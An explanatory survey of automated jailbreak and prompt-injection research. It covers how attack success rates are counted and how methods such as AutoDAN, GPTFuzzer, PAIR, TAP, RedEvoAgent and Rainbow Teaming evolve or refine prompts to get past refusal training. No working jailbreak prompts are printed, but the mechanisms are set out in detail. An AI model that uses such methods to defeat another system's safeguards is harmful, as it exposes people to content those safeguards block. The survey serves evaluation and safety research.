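# Evolutionary and agentic red teaming of language models, and what reported attack success rates mean

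## How automated red teaming works and what an attack success rate counts

Red teaming a language model means attacking it to find out where its safeguards fail. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building weapons, and red teamers look for inputs that get the model to answer anyway. Testers traditionally reported examples of what they found. Now they often report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on a list that an attack got the model to fulfil. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) object that researchers rank models by safety and attacks by strength using ASRs that often measure different things.

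### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who rewords or disguises a request that the model would normally refuse until the model answers it. In a prompt injection, the attacker gets the model to treat a piece of text as an instruction, which diverts the model from its task. The injection is direct if the user types the text to override the application developer's instructions, and indirect if a third party hides it in a web page, email or document that the model later fetches. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attributes the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel.

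An attack can be both a jailbreak and an injection. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines a jailbreak by its aim, getting the model to produce content it was safety-trained to refuse, and an injection by its mechanism, overriding an instruction the model should trust. Tricking a translation tool into writing computer code is only an injection, because it breaks the application's rules and not the model's safety training. If someone wraps a harmful request in a story and sends it to a model with no developer instructions, that is only an attempted jailbreak, because there is no trusted instruction to override.

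### Why testers automated the work

In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after hostile users got it to send racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed that one. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) took the case as a warning about hand-written tests. Paying people to write tests is expensive, so too few get written, and those few are too alike. Instead, they had one language model write questions for the chatbot under test and a trained classifier flag the offensive replies. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%.

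Perez and colleagues meant the loop to complement human testers, and their data suggest that it does. Paid human adversaries had written questions for an earlier dataset, and 36% of these were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the questions from the simplest automated method. Rather than provoking the chatbot as people did, the automated method mostly found innocent-looking questions that still drew bad replies.

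Models have multiplied since, which strengthens the case for automation. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argues that manual testers cannot cover the range of situations a model will meet. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that expert testing is hard to reproduce and to repeat for every new version. Its automated search found 47 validated vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while human experts allowed the same number of queries found 12. The ratio of roughly four to one is a rough guide at best, because it comes from one model and the team scored the results with its own detector.

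### Goals, attack, target and judge

An experiment of this kind has four parts. The goal is one harmful request from a benchmark. The attack turns the goal into a prompt, using a fixed template, an algorithm, or an attacker model (a language model that writes or rewrites attack prompts). The target model responds to the prompt. The judge, which can be a simple rule, a classifier, another language model or a person, decides whether the response counts as a success. An injection experiment has the same parts, except that the attacker's objective replaces the harmful request.

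The target of an attack is a model together with its settings. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) can change what the model refuses, and so can the temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the maximum response length could move the ASR by up to 30% under judges that search for set phrases, and they fixed that maximum at 512 tokens (word fragments) for everyone.

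The goals usually come from a few public lists. AdvBench, which appeared with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), contains 500 harmful strings that the attacker must make the target reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful behaviours, phrased as instructions, where any reasonable attempt to comply counts. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, count 520 behaviours and object that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions. An attack that works only on that topic can therefore succeed on nearly 5% of the behaviours.

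HarmBench is broader, with 510 behaviours across seven subjects, from cybercrime to misinformation. Of these, 200 are plain requests in the style of AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of context, and 110 come with an image. Mazeika and colleagues reserve 410 behaviours for testing and 100 for tuning attacks and defences. They added the contextual and image-based items partly because a search engine can already answer many ordinary harmful requests, whereas the answer to a question about one particular document is much harder to look up. *AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) uses only part of HarmBench, drawing its goals from the 200 plain requests.

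Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT benchmark has 313 prompts in six categories of conduct that all the major providers they checked forbid. They kept a prompt only if those providers' latest models refused it and a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour, so that a grader can tell a good answer from a bad one. The benchmark includes an automated judge that gives credit for specific and convincing content rather than for simply not refusing.

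Such filtering is worthwhile. Chouldechova and colleagues examined another research team's list of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, on which models had been counted as failing between 31% and 52% of the time without any attack. Some of the prompts asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps, and answering those is not clearly a failure.

### Evolutionary search

There are far too many possible prompts to try at random, so many attacks use methods modeled on evolution. A guessing game shows how this works. The hidden five-digit number is 72941, and after each guess the player learns only how many digits are in the right place. A random guess has one chance in 100,000 of being correct.

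An evolutionary search starts with a population of candidates and gives each a fitness, the score used to decide which to keep. Suppose the candidates are guesses at a hidden five-digit code, and fitness is the number of digits that match the code in the same position. The search receives only this total, not which digits are right. The guesses 72035, 58641, 40842 and 31600 score 2, 2, 1 and 0, so selection keeps the first two. Crossover then builds a new candidate from parts of both: the first two digits of 72035 and the last three of 58641 make 72641, which scores 4. Mutation changes one digit at random. Most mutations of 72641 lower the score or leave it unchanged, but one in 45 turns the 6 into a 9 and completes the code.

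In red teaming, the candidates are prompts, and a verdict on the target's response serves as the score. Wei and colleagues mutate prompts by changing words, sentence structure or context, and keep a variant if it scores better or adds something new. A search's archive is the set of candidates it stores for later breeding.

The analogy with the game fails when a target flatly refuses every prompt. The game gives partial credit, but here every candidate scores zero, so selection has no basis for choosing among them. Attackers therefore look for a graded signal. Yuan and colleagues, for example, let their systems read the judge's confidence in its verdict as well as the verdict itself.

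Their systems are also "agentic", a word that the field uses loosely. Yuan and colleagues mean a process that carries out a task in several steps on its own, calling language models repeatedly in different roles or with tools, and keeping a memory between calls. For example, one model might propose an attack prompt, another might criticise it, and a record of past failures might shape the next proposal. People usually design such systems, but in *AGENTICRED* a language model called the meta agent designs them. It doesn't write individual prompts, so evolution acts on the red-teaming systems.

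### What the attacker has access to

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the target model's internals and can use its parameters to calculate which small changes to a prompt would make a given response more likely. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. NIST calls the cases in between grey-box. Access also varies among black-box services, since some return the probabilities of words along with the text.

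Models also differ in how their makers release them. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, whether or not its maker also sells access to it. A commercial, or closed, model is reachable only through its maker's service, so outsiders cannot run white-box attacks on it. Researchers often treat open-weight models as black boxes too. Yuan and colleagues ran Llama and Qwen models on their own machines but gave their attack systems only a function for sending prompts and reading responses.

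What an ASR means for safety also depends on whether the model is open-weight or closed. Someone who has a model's parameters can retrain it to stop refusing, without a jailbreak, so a low ASR indicates less protection for an open-weight model than for a closed one. With a closed model, the tester may be attacking both the model and any filters its maker has put around it, and the terms of service may forbid the test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, limited their first full release to eight open-weight models partly for that reason. Attackers can reach closed models indirectly by transfer, which means developing an attack on one model and using it against another. In an adaptive attack, by contrast, the attacker tunes the attack to the particular defence it faces.

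### Counting successes

Yuan and colleagues write the attack success rate as

ASR = E[J(T(A(I)), I)]

which is easiest to read from the inside out. I is a goal from the benchmark. A is the attack, and A(I) is the prompt that it produces for that goal. T is the target, so T(A(I)) is the target's response. J is the judge, which compares the response with the original goal and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. E is the average over all the goals.

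Suppose an attack writes one prompt for each of ten goals, and the target refuses four. The judge finds that five of the other six responses fulfill their goals and that one rambles without saying anything useful. The ASR is 5/10, or 50%. A more lenient judge that counted every response except a refusal as a success would have given 60%.

Now suppose that the target would have answered one of the ten goals without an attack. The baseline is then 10%, and the attack accounts for at most four of the five successes. Maple and colleagues measure the baseline by sending every request both plain and disguised. Across their eight models, the share of unsafe responses was 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for disguised ones, so the baseline was about 59% of the rate under attack.

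An attack success rate (ASR) can count responses or goals. Suppose an attack sends three prompts for each of ten goals, and the judge marks six of the thirty responses as successful, covering five of the goals. The ASR is 20% if it counts responses and 50% if it counts goals. Maple and colleagues define the ASR as a share of responses. Chouldechova and colleagues note that published rates generally count goals, despite the word "attack", and that papers differ in what they count as achieving a goal. A one-shot ASR scores a single response per goal. A best-of-K ASR counts a goal as achieved if any of up to K responses succeeds, so extra responses can raise the rate but never lower it.

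The formula also doesn't show how much searching A required. It contains one call to the target, but the attack may have made thousands while searching for its prompt. The query budget is the number of calls an attack may make per goal, and it can differ enormously between two attacks with the same ASR. The systems in *AGENTICRED* can query both the target and the judge during the search, and they stop once the judge reports a success.

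Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published rates while assembling their benchmark. They attribute this partly to the lack of a standard definition of a successful jailbreak, and also mention newer targets and attacks optimised against one model. Rates can differ widely without anyone miscounting. One team might send a hundred goals to a model in plain words, score one response to each with a strict judge, and find two successes. Another might give a search algorithm a large query budget against the same model, accept the best of many responses, and succeed on every goal. The first team would correctly report 2% and the second 100%.

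## Improving prompts by genetic search and by attacker models

An automated attack needs a way to make new prompts from old ones. Genetic search recombines and alters the best prompts found so far. An attacker model reads the target's reply and writes another prompt in response. The two methods overlap, because the genetic systems also use a language model to make many of the changes.

Most of these systems date from 2023 and 2024 and were tested on models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so their headline scores are out of date. The comparisons within each experiment remain more useful because they show which parts of a system made it effective.

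### Genetic search over prompt text

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a jailbreak prompt that internet users wrote by hand. A language model rewrites this prompt many times, varying the words and sentence structure while keeping the gist, and the rewrites form the first population. The search therefore begins near a prompt that has worked before.

AutoDAN can rank prompts even when the target refuses all of them. A prompt's fitness is the natural logarithm of the probability that the target would begin its reply with a particular phrase of agreement. If that probability is one in a million for one refused prompt and one in a thousand for another, their fitnesses are about −13.8 and −6.9, so the second ranks higher although neither works yet. The calculation requires the target's word probabilities, and Liu and colleagues ran the search as a white-box attack on open-weight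 models.

AutoDAN carries a fixed share of each generation, the fittest prompts, into the next one unchanged, so the best score cannot get worse. To fill the remaining places, it draws parents at random, with better odds for fitter prompts. It swaps sentences between some parents at several points, and a language model then rewrites some of the offspring. AutoDAN also searches over individual words. It gives each word the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, averages that with the word's score from the previous round, and replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with high-scoring words. The loop ends when the target's reply contains no phrase from a list of stock refusals, or when the iterations run out.

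Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, using requests from AdvBench. The handwritten prompt alone succeeded on 2% of the requests, and a basic genetic search succeeded on 27%. Starting the search from the handwritten prompt raised the rate to 42%, using a language model to mutate the prompts raised it to 56%, and adding the word-level search raised it to 61%. Most of the improvement over the basic search came from starting with the handwritten prompt and having a language model rewrite it.

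AutoDAN's prompts also read like ordinary text. GCG, the main automated attack before AutoDAN, was released with AdvBench and uses the target's gradients to build strings of gibberish. A filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns too low a probability cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 45% to zero but left AutoDAN's unchanged.

AutoDAN is slow, taking about twelve minutes per request on a data-centre graphics processor. It also did badly on Llama 2 when the model had a robust system prompt, and the 61% comes from tests without one. Liu and colleagues compare this failure to a vanishing gradient, a signal too weak to guide the search. Prompts evolved on Llama 2 worked on the weaker Vicuna-7B for 73% of requests, but prompts evolved on Vicuna worked on Llama 2 for only 6%.

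A black-box attacker cannot calculate AutoDAN's fitness. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses another graded signal. It evolves templates, which are reusable texts with a slot for the goal, by putting 100 different questions into each new template and scoring it by the share that the target answers. This score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, even when each reply is simply a success or a failure.

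GPTFuzzer takes its structure from fuzzing, which tests software with masses of altered inputs. It starts with a pool of 77 templates that people had shared online. In each round, it picks one and has ChatGPT alter it in one of five ways: writing something new in the same style, merging it with a second template, adding text at the beginning, shortening it, or rephrasing it. A small classifier trained on hand-labelled responses judges the target's replies. An altered template joins the pool if it succeeds at least once; otherwise, GPTFuzzer discards it. The pool is therefore an archive that selects for success directly and for variety only indirectly. The loop stops when the query budget runs out.

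Picking the next template involves a trade-off. A search that always picks the best performer keeps breeding one family, and a search that picks at random wastes queries on duds. One standard compromise gives each template the score

score = r̄ + c √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

where r̄ is the template's average reward, n is the number of times the search has picked it, N is the number of rounds so far, and c sets how much weight neglected templates get. Take c = 0.5 after 100 rounds. A template with an average reward of 0.4 and 30 turns behind it scores 0.4 + 0.27 = 0.67. A template with an average of only 0.2 but just 3 turns scores 0.2 + 0.76 = 0.96, so it goes next.

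Yu and colleagues found that this rule could still get stuck on one lineage. Their final version arranges the templates in a family tree, with each mutant below its parent, and moves down from the root by choosing the best-scoring child at each step. It sometimes stops partway so that an older template gets another turn, and it gives smaller rewards for successes deep in the tree. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the best single template from this version worked on 60% of the questions, compared with 55% for the earlier rule, 37% for choosing templates at random, and 29% for taking turns. Restricting the search to one kind of alteration also lowered the success rate, to between 47% with merging alone and 23% with shortening alone.

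Before any evolution, one handwritten template already worked on 99 of the 100 questions against ChatGPT, so a high success rate on that model is almost no evidence that the search helped. The Llama 2 result is more informative, because the best handwritten template worked on only 20% of the questions there. But the search could use up to 50,000 queries, and the 60% rate was measured on the same questions that guided the search.

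A better test used the 46 questions that no handwritten template had gotten Llama 2 to answer. GPTFuzzer was allowed up to 500 queries per question. When it started from the five best templates, it got answers to all 46, after 22 queries on average. It got answers to 21 even when it started only from templates that had never worked on Llama 2. Many close variants of known jailbreaks evidently still work after a model has been trained to refuse the originals.

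Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the new templates tend to share expressions and structures with the old ones, and that the search rarely finds a new kind of attack. GPTFuzzer also leaves the question itself undisguised, so a keyword filter could catch it, and its many queries could get an attacker blocked.

### Attacker models that read the target's reply

When ChatGPT alters a template for GPTFuzzer, it doesn't see how the target responded to the last one. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces PAIR, which shows the attacker model those responses. The attacker receives the goal, some worked examples, and instructions to use one of three approaches: role-play, logical appeal or an appeal to authority. It writes a prompt, and the target answers with no memory of earlier attempts. If the judge decides the attempt failed,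 PAIR adds the prompt, reply and verdict to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker writes a short assessment of what to improve, along with a new prompt.

By default, PAIR runs up to 30 of these conversations in parallel for at most three rounds each, a limit of 90 queries per goal, and stops at the first success. Against Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model with little safety training, it succeeded on 88% of 100 goals with an average of ten queries per success, compared with a budget of around 256,000 for GCG. Its success rate was 48% on GPT-4, 4% on Llama 2 and 0% on Claude 2.

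PAIR stands for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, but refinement seems to matter less than the name suggests. Chao and colleagues found that success was most likely on the first or second attempt in a conversation, with diminishing returns after that. Beyond 50 rounds, the attacker got stuck in a loop. In a separate test, removing the written assessment lowered the success rate on Vicuna from 93% to 87%, while removing the worked examples lowered it to 76%. The role-play instructions alone produced 82 of the 88 jailbreaks. PAIR probably succeeds mostly by starting many fresh conversations with good instructions, and less by learning from refusals.

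*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, a method that turns PAIR's separate conversations into a search tree. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations on each current prompt. An evaluator model deletes the variations that are off topic, and TAP sends only the rest to the target. The evaluator then scores each reply from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as success and ends the search. Otherwise, TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts for the next round, up to ten rounds in total. With one variation per prompt and no deletions, TAP is equivalent to a single PAIR conversation.

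Mehrotra and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, with GPT-4-Turbo as the target:

| Version | Success rate | Average queries per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| No deletion of off-topic prompts | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching | 48% | 33.1 |

The comparison was fair to the version without branching, because the team ran it 40 times per goal and counted the goal as achieved if any run succeeded. Deleting off-topic prompts was mainly meant to save queries, but it also raised the success rate. Mehrotra and colleagues explain that only ten prompts survive each round, so off-topic ones can crowd out all the useful ones. A prompt that drifts into a harmless question will get an answer, but that answer doesn't serve the attack's goal.

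On 50 AdvBench requests, TAP achieved a 94% success rate against GPT-4o, compared with 78% for PAIR, and used 60% fewer queries. Against Claude 3 Opus, its success rate was 60%, with 116 queries per goal. The rate against Llama 2 was again very low, at 4%. GPT-4 both guided the search and judged the final outcomes, which could inflate the success rates, though the team's own blind grading gave qualitatively similar results.

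In PAIR and TAP, each prompt to the target starts a new conversation. *X-Teaming* (2025) spreads the attack over several turns and divides the work among several agents. A planner generates strategies, each with a persona, a context, an approach and a plan for every turn. The attacker writes the first message from the plan, and each later message from the plan and the conversation so far. A verifier checks the target's replies. According to *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, the system starts over with a different strategy if the attack has not succeeded after the last turn.

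X-Teaming can also revise a message within a turn using TextGrad, which rewrites text based on a language model's written criticism. The defaults allow seven turns and four revisions per turn, so a conversation counted as one success may have included up to 28 revisions. According to *ATTCK-R* (2026), which adapted the system for its own experiments, the original tests mostly used models with little or no added protection.

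### Carrying lessons from one goal to the next

PAIR and TAP start from scratch with each new goal, without reusing what worked on earlier ones. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) discovers attack strategies, stores them in plain language and retrieves them for later goals. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, liken this to the way human testers carry an exploit from one request to the next. They also cite another team's direct comparison, in which TAP did better despite having no such memory.

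Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *RedEvoAgent* that a past attack retrieved for a similar-looking request may not suit the present one, and that a record with several steps doesn't show which step made the difference. They replace the records with a single page of advice, called the skill, which condenses lessons from many attacks and is included in the attacker's instructions every time.

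RedEvoAgent attacks models that run inside Claude Code or Codex, two products that let a model edit files and run commands. The attacker model, GPT-4o mini, gets up to 20 steps per goal. At each step it either sends the current prompt to the target or rewrites it with one of seven tools, including GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer's templates. Unlike the systems in *AGENTICRED*, this loop stays fixed, and only the skill evolves.

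To write the skill, the system first tries each tool alone on a set of training goals. It then runs the attacker on the same goals, logs every step, and credits each success to the last tool applied before the prompt that worked. Without that rule, a tool that the attacker uses out of habit would look effective just because it appears in many successful logs. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8 for two of the three targets, reads the logs in small batches and proposes a few edits. The new version replaces the old one only if it scores higher on separate validation goals. After four rounds, Zhang and colleagues test the last accepted version on goals that were not used to develop it.

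On Agent Security Bench, with MiniMax-M2.5 running in Claude Code, the attacker succeeded on 77.5% of 280 test goals without a skill and on 93.2% with one. With the skill, it also used 1.8 tools per goal instead of 3.0. But plain requests with no attack succeeded 72.5% of the time, and FlipAttack, a tool that disguises the text of a request, reached 91.8% alone, so the evolved skill beat it by only about four goals out of 280. When Zhang and colleagues left the measurements of individual tools out of the skill, the rate fell to 76.9%, no better than with no skill. In this setting, the skill may have helped mainly by indicating which tool to try first.

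AgentHarm, a benchmark that scores how much of a harmful task the target carries out, left more room for improvement. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code, plain requests scored 47.7 out of 100. The attacker without a skill did worse than plain requests, scoring 34.3. FlipAttack scored 67.9, and the attacker with the evolved skill scored 74.3.

On the same benchmark, with MiniMax as the target, the last accepted edit raised the validation score from 18.5 to 28.1 but lowered the test score from 28.8 to 20.8. There were only 20 validation goals, and the new advice concentrated on two tools that happened to suit them. A rival system, MAJIC, scored 22.6 on that target.

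### How strong the attacker must be

All of these systems depend on a language model to write or choose prompts, so it matters how good that model is. Chao and colleagues tried three attackers in PAIR against the same target. Mixtral succeeded on 88% of goals, Vicuna on 78% and GPT-3.5, by their count the largest of the three, on 69%. They suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and because it had more trouble keeping to the required format. A fair test of attackers' ability therefore has to deal with their refusals first.

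Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned 22 open-weight models to stop them from refusing, checked that their general ability had barely changed, and used them to attack 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This gave more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The team ran PAIR and TAP, along with PAP, which draws on a list of persuasion techniques, and Crescendo, which escalates over several turns. Each attack made about 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench goals. A separate judge scored every response afterwards, and the reported success rates are best-of-25. For each pair, the analysis uses the most successful attack.

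The measure of capability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law and scored from 0 to 1. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. A target's vulnerability fell slowly as its score approached the strongest attacker's, about 0.62, and fell quickly above that.

To turn this into a prediction, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve for each target. They first converted every rate and exam score with the function logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. In these terms the relationship is a straight line, and for the median target it is

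logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

When attacker and target score the same, the bracket is zero and the predicted ASR is 31%. If the attacker scores 0.80 and the target 0.62, the prediction is 68%. If the scores are swapped, it is 9%. The formula therefore implies that a model already in use, if it doesn't change, becomes easier to break each time someone releases a stronger open-weight model that can serve as the attacker.

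The curve predicts low success rates against targets stronger than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues apply it to a human red teamer with an assumed score of 0.898. The predicted success rate is 11% against a target scoring 0.95 and 0.7% against one scoring 0.99. The researchers conclude that manual red teaming will lose effectiveness as models surpass people, and that automated red teaming will have to take over.

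Two results support the curve. A version fitted only to targets from the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the success rates on the closed reasoning models. And when the team reran PAIR with ClearHarm, a list of unambiguously dangerous requests, every attacker's success rate rose, but stronger attackers still did better.

The human forecast is much less reliable. It treats a person as a language model with a certain exam score, running one of four fixed attacks, whereas people invent new tactics and reuse them. The logit scale also magnifies small differences near the top of the exam, so the step from 0.95 to 0.99 is nearly twice as large as the step from 0.62 to 0.80. The exam doesn't measure how much safety training a model has had. Four early Llama models, including all three sizes of Llama 2, were far more robust than expected from their scores, and the team excluded them from the median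 curve.

Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their exam scores in fields such as psychology, health and philosophy than with their scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the underlying skill is persuasion, but they stress that a correlation doesn't establish this, and a multiple-choice exam is an odd way to measure persuasiveness.

### Weak attackers in well-designed systems

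TAP's results fit the curve poorly. Its attacker was Vicuna-13B, which scored 0.25 in Panfilov and colleagues' tests. For an attacker with that score and a target that scores 0.62, the median curve predicts a success rate of about 3%. Mehrotra and colleagues got 94% with Vicuna-13B against GPT-4o, OpenAI's latest model at the time. Against Llama-2-7B, which scores lower than Vicuna-13B, they got 4%, while the curve would predict roughly 40%. Capability alone would suggest the opposite order for these two targets.

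Several differences between the two studies probably contribute. Panfilov and colleagues gave every target a protective system prompt, limited TAP to 25 prompts per goal, and used different goals and a different judge. They also used each attacker as its own evaluator, whereas in the other study GPT-4 removed Vicuna's bad prompts and selected its good ones. It is unclear how much GPT-4 helped. When Panfilov and colleagues changed the judge inside PAIR, the best-of-25 rate barely changed. That result may not apply to TAP, because TAP's evaluator decides which prompts survive to the next round and PAIR's judge doesn't.

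GPTFuzzer used ChatGPT to rewrite templates written by people. The ideas came from those people, and ChatGPT had no special information about stronger models. Even so, at least one of the five best templates worked on GPT-4 for more than 60 of 100 new questions, and on Claude 2 for more than 90.

RedEvoAgent's skill also helps small attackers. Zhang and colleagues evolved the skill with GPT-4o mini, then gave it to Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Qwen3-4B's attack success rate against MiniMax rose from 83.3% to 90.6%. This is weaker evidence than it looks because plain requests already succeed 72.5% of the time. Qwen3-4B also relied on tools built mostly by other researchers and on advice written by Claude Opus 4.8.

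So the curve seems to apply when a model has to come up with its own ideas in a simple loop with a small query budget. Human templates, ready-made tools and a stronger evaluator all make the attacker's exam score matter less. In Panfilov and colleagues' data, switching to a better attack also shifted the curve and let weaker attackers succeed against stronger targets. A low success rate from a weak attacker in a simple loop is therefore poor evidence that a strong target is safe.

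Training a model specifically to jailbreak others could also make it a good attacker even if it is weak in general. Panfilov and colleagues concede that their framework would miss such a model, but they note that attackers trained against one target have so far often transferred poorly to newer ones.

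## Searching for varied attacks instead of one strong attack

PAIR and TAP stop as soon as one prompt gets the target to comply. One success proves that a safeguard can fail, but to repair it, developers also need to know how many different ways there are to get around it. A search that rewards only success tends to return to whatever worked last time, as GPTFuzzer did when it kept producing variants of one family of templates. Quality-diversity search instead looks for a collection of candidates that all work well and differ from one another.

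### A grid with one winner per cell

Most red teaming of this kind builds on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The tester chooses a few features on which prompts can differ, such as the kind of harm they ask for and the style of attack. Each feature becomes one axis of a grid, called the archive, and each cell stores the highest-scoring prompt found so far with that combination of features. In every round, the algorithm picks a stored prompt at random, alters it, scores the result and works out which cell it belongs in. The new prompt is stored if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the prompt already there, regardless of the scores in other cells.

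Suppose a judge scores prompts from 0 for a flat refusal to 1 for full compliance, and a small archive looks like this:

| | Role play | Appeal to authority |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Hacking | 0.4 | empty |

The algorithm picks the fraud prompt that uses role play and turns it into a hacking prompt that uses role play. The new prompt scores 0.5, and the one already in the cell for hacking and role play scores 0.4, so the new prompt replaces it. The other three cells don't change.

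MAP-Elites keeps both the new prompt and its parent, whereas a search for the single best prompt would have discarded the new one because it scores lower. If the next alteration produced a hacking prompt that appeals to authority, MAP-Elites would store it even if it scored only 0.1, because its cell is empty.

### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use quality-diversity search against language models. Its grid has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles.

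Unlike plain MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before it writes the prompt. It draws a stored prompt at random and picks a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts do badly. An attacker model rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new risk category and then to fit the new attack style. The system discards the rewrite if its wording is too close to the original prompt's, which happens about 24% of the time. Otherwise it sends the rewrite to the target. A judge model compares the target's answer with its answer to the cell's current prompt, and whichever prompt produced the more unsafe answer occupies the cell.

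Samvelyan and colleagues had the judge compare answers because a numerical score has a ceiling. Once a prompt gets full marks, a better one can't score higher. They also cite evidence that language models' judgments match people's more often when the models compare two answers than when they grade one.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked on two small Llama models, and 98% worked on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search could choose its own requests within each category, so it could settle on easy ones. When Samvelyan and colleagues gave the search 100 specific requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, it succeeded on 41 according to one classifier and 7 according to another, even though each prompt had four chances. PAIR, with the same attacker model, succeeded on 11 and 1, respectively.

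The search did worse when the team stopped it from reusing stored prompts, and also when they kept each prompt's descendants in the same cell as the original. An attack that works for one kind of harm is evidently a good starting point for another.

Samvelyan and colleagues also ran the search 15 times against Llama-2-7B-chat and trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs. The success rate of the held-out prompts from the other three runs fell from 92% to 0.3%, with little change in the model's general abilities. But when they ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the resulting archive worked. The 39% is a better measure of the remaining weaknesses, because the held-out prompts came from searches against the old model and probably resembled the training prompts.

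### Bigger archives and simpler searches

Rainbow Teaming discards a good prompt whenever it finds a better one for the same cell. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) lets each cell hold any number of prompts. It adds a new prompt if a judge model estimates a probability above 60% that the target's answer is unsafe. Scoring 20 new prompts separately takes 20 judgements, whereas comparing each of them with 100 stored prompts would take 2,000.

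Against Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, RainbowPlus collected 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Dang and colleagues report that the two systems' prompts were equally diverse, scoring 0.84 out of 1. But to save computation, they calculated RainbowPlus's score from only the best prompt in each cell, so it doesn't show whether the other 10,000 or so prompts were new attacks or rewordings.

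In one of the tests on Ministral-8B, 87% of RainbowPlus's prompts worked, compared with 54% of Rainbow Teaming's. Part of that gap may come from the attacker model, which had 3 billion parameters, whereas the original Rainbow Teaming experiments used one with 70 billion. On HarmBench, RainbowPlus had an average attack success rate of 81.1% across twelve targets, slightly higher than AutoDAN-Turbo's 77.2%. Ten of those targets were open-weight models of about 7 billion parameters. On GPT-4.1 Nano, a commercial model, RainbowPlus's rate was 6% and AutoDAN-Turbo's was 20.5%.

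*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) evolves short recipes instead of prompt text. Each recipe names a strategy, such as role play or a hypothetical scenario, and an encoding that disguises the letters. Software assembles the prompt from ready-made parts. Six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length give a grid of 216 cells.

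The models had different weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini was vulnerable to encoded hypothetical scenarios but refused direct requests and role play. Gemini 2.0 Flash was vulnerable to encoded direct requests but refused appeals to authority. Mitra argues that such a map is more useful to a developer than a single safety score because it shows what to fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave evasive answers to everything and never scored above 0.4, so the search had no better candidates to build on.

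These profiles are tentative. All the prompts carried the same placeholder, a request for help with something unspecified and harmful, so a high score means that the model complied, not that it gave dangerous help. The judge only looked for refusal phrases and misclassified about 12% of the 50 responses Mitra checked by hand. The models were also old by 2026. The study may not have needed evolution, since there were only 36 pairs of strategy and encoding, and the budget of 900 prompts per commercial model was enough to try each pair 25 times.

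### How to tell whether two attacks differ

The easiest way to measure variety is to count filled cells. Mitra's search filled 36 of 216, or 17%. But a refused prompt can also fill a cell, and some cells may be impossible to fill because a prompt's strategy and encoding largely determine its length.

A full grid can also contain the same attack in many cells. Rainbow Teaming's categories overlap, and the system doesn't check that a rewrite belongs in the cell it was meant for. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched off the filter that rejects rewrites too similar to their parents, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%. By that measure alone the new archive was better, but the search had begun to reuse effective prompts across cells. They detected this with self-BLEU, which measures how much the texts in a collection overlap in wording, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical texts. It rose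 from 0.42 to 0.79.

Self-BLEU can also be misleading, because two prompts can use the same trick while sharing few words. RainbowPlus's diversity score is one minus self-BLEU, calculated on single words, so replacing words with synonyms is enough to raise it.

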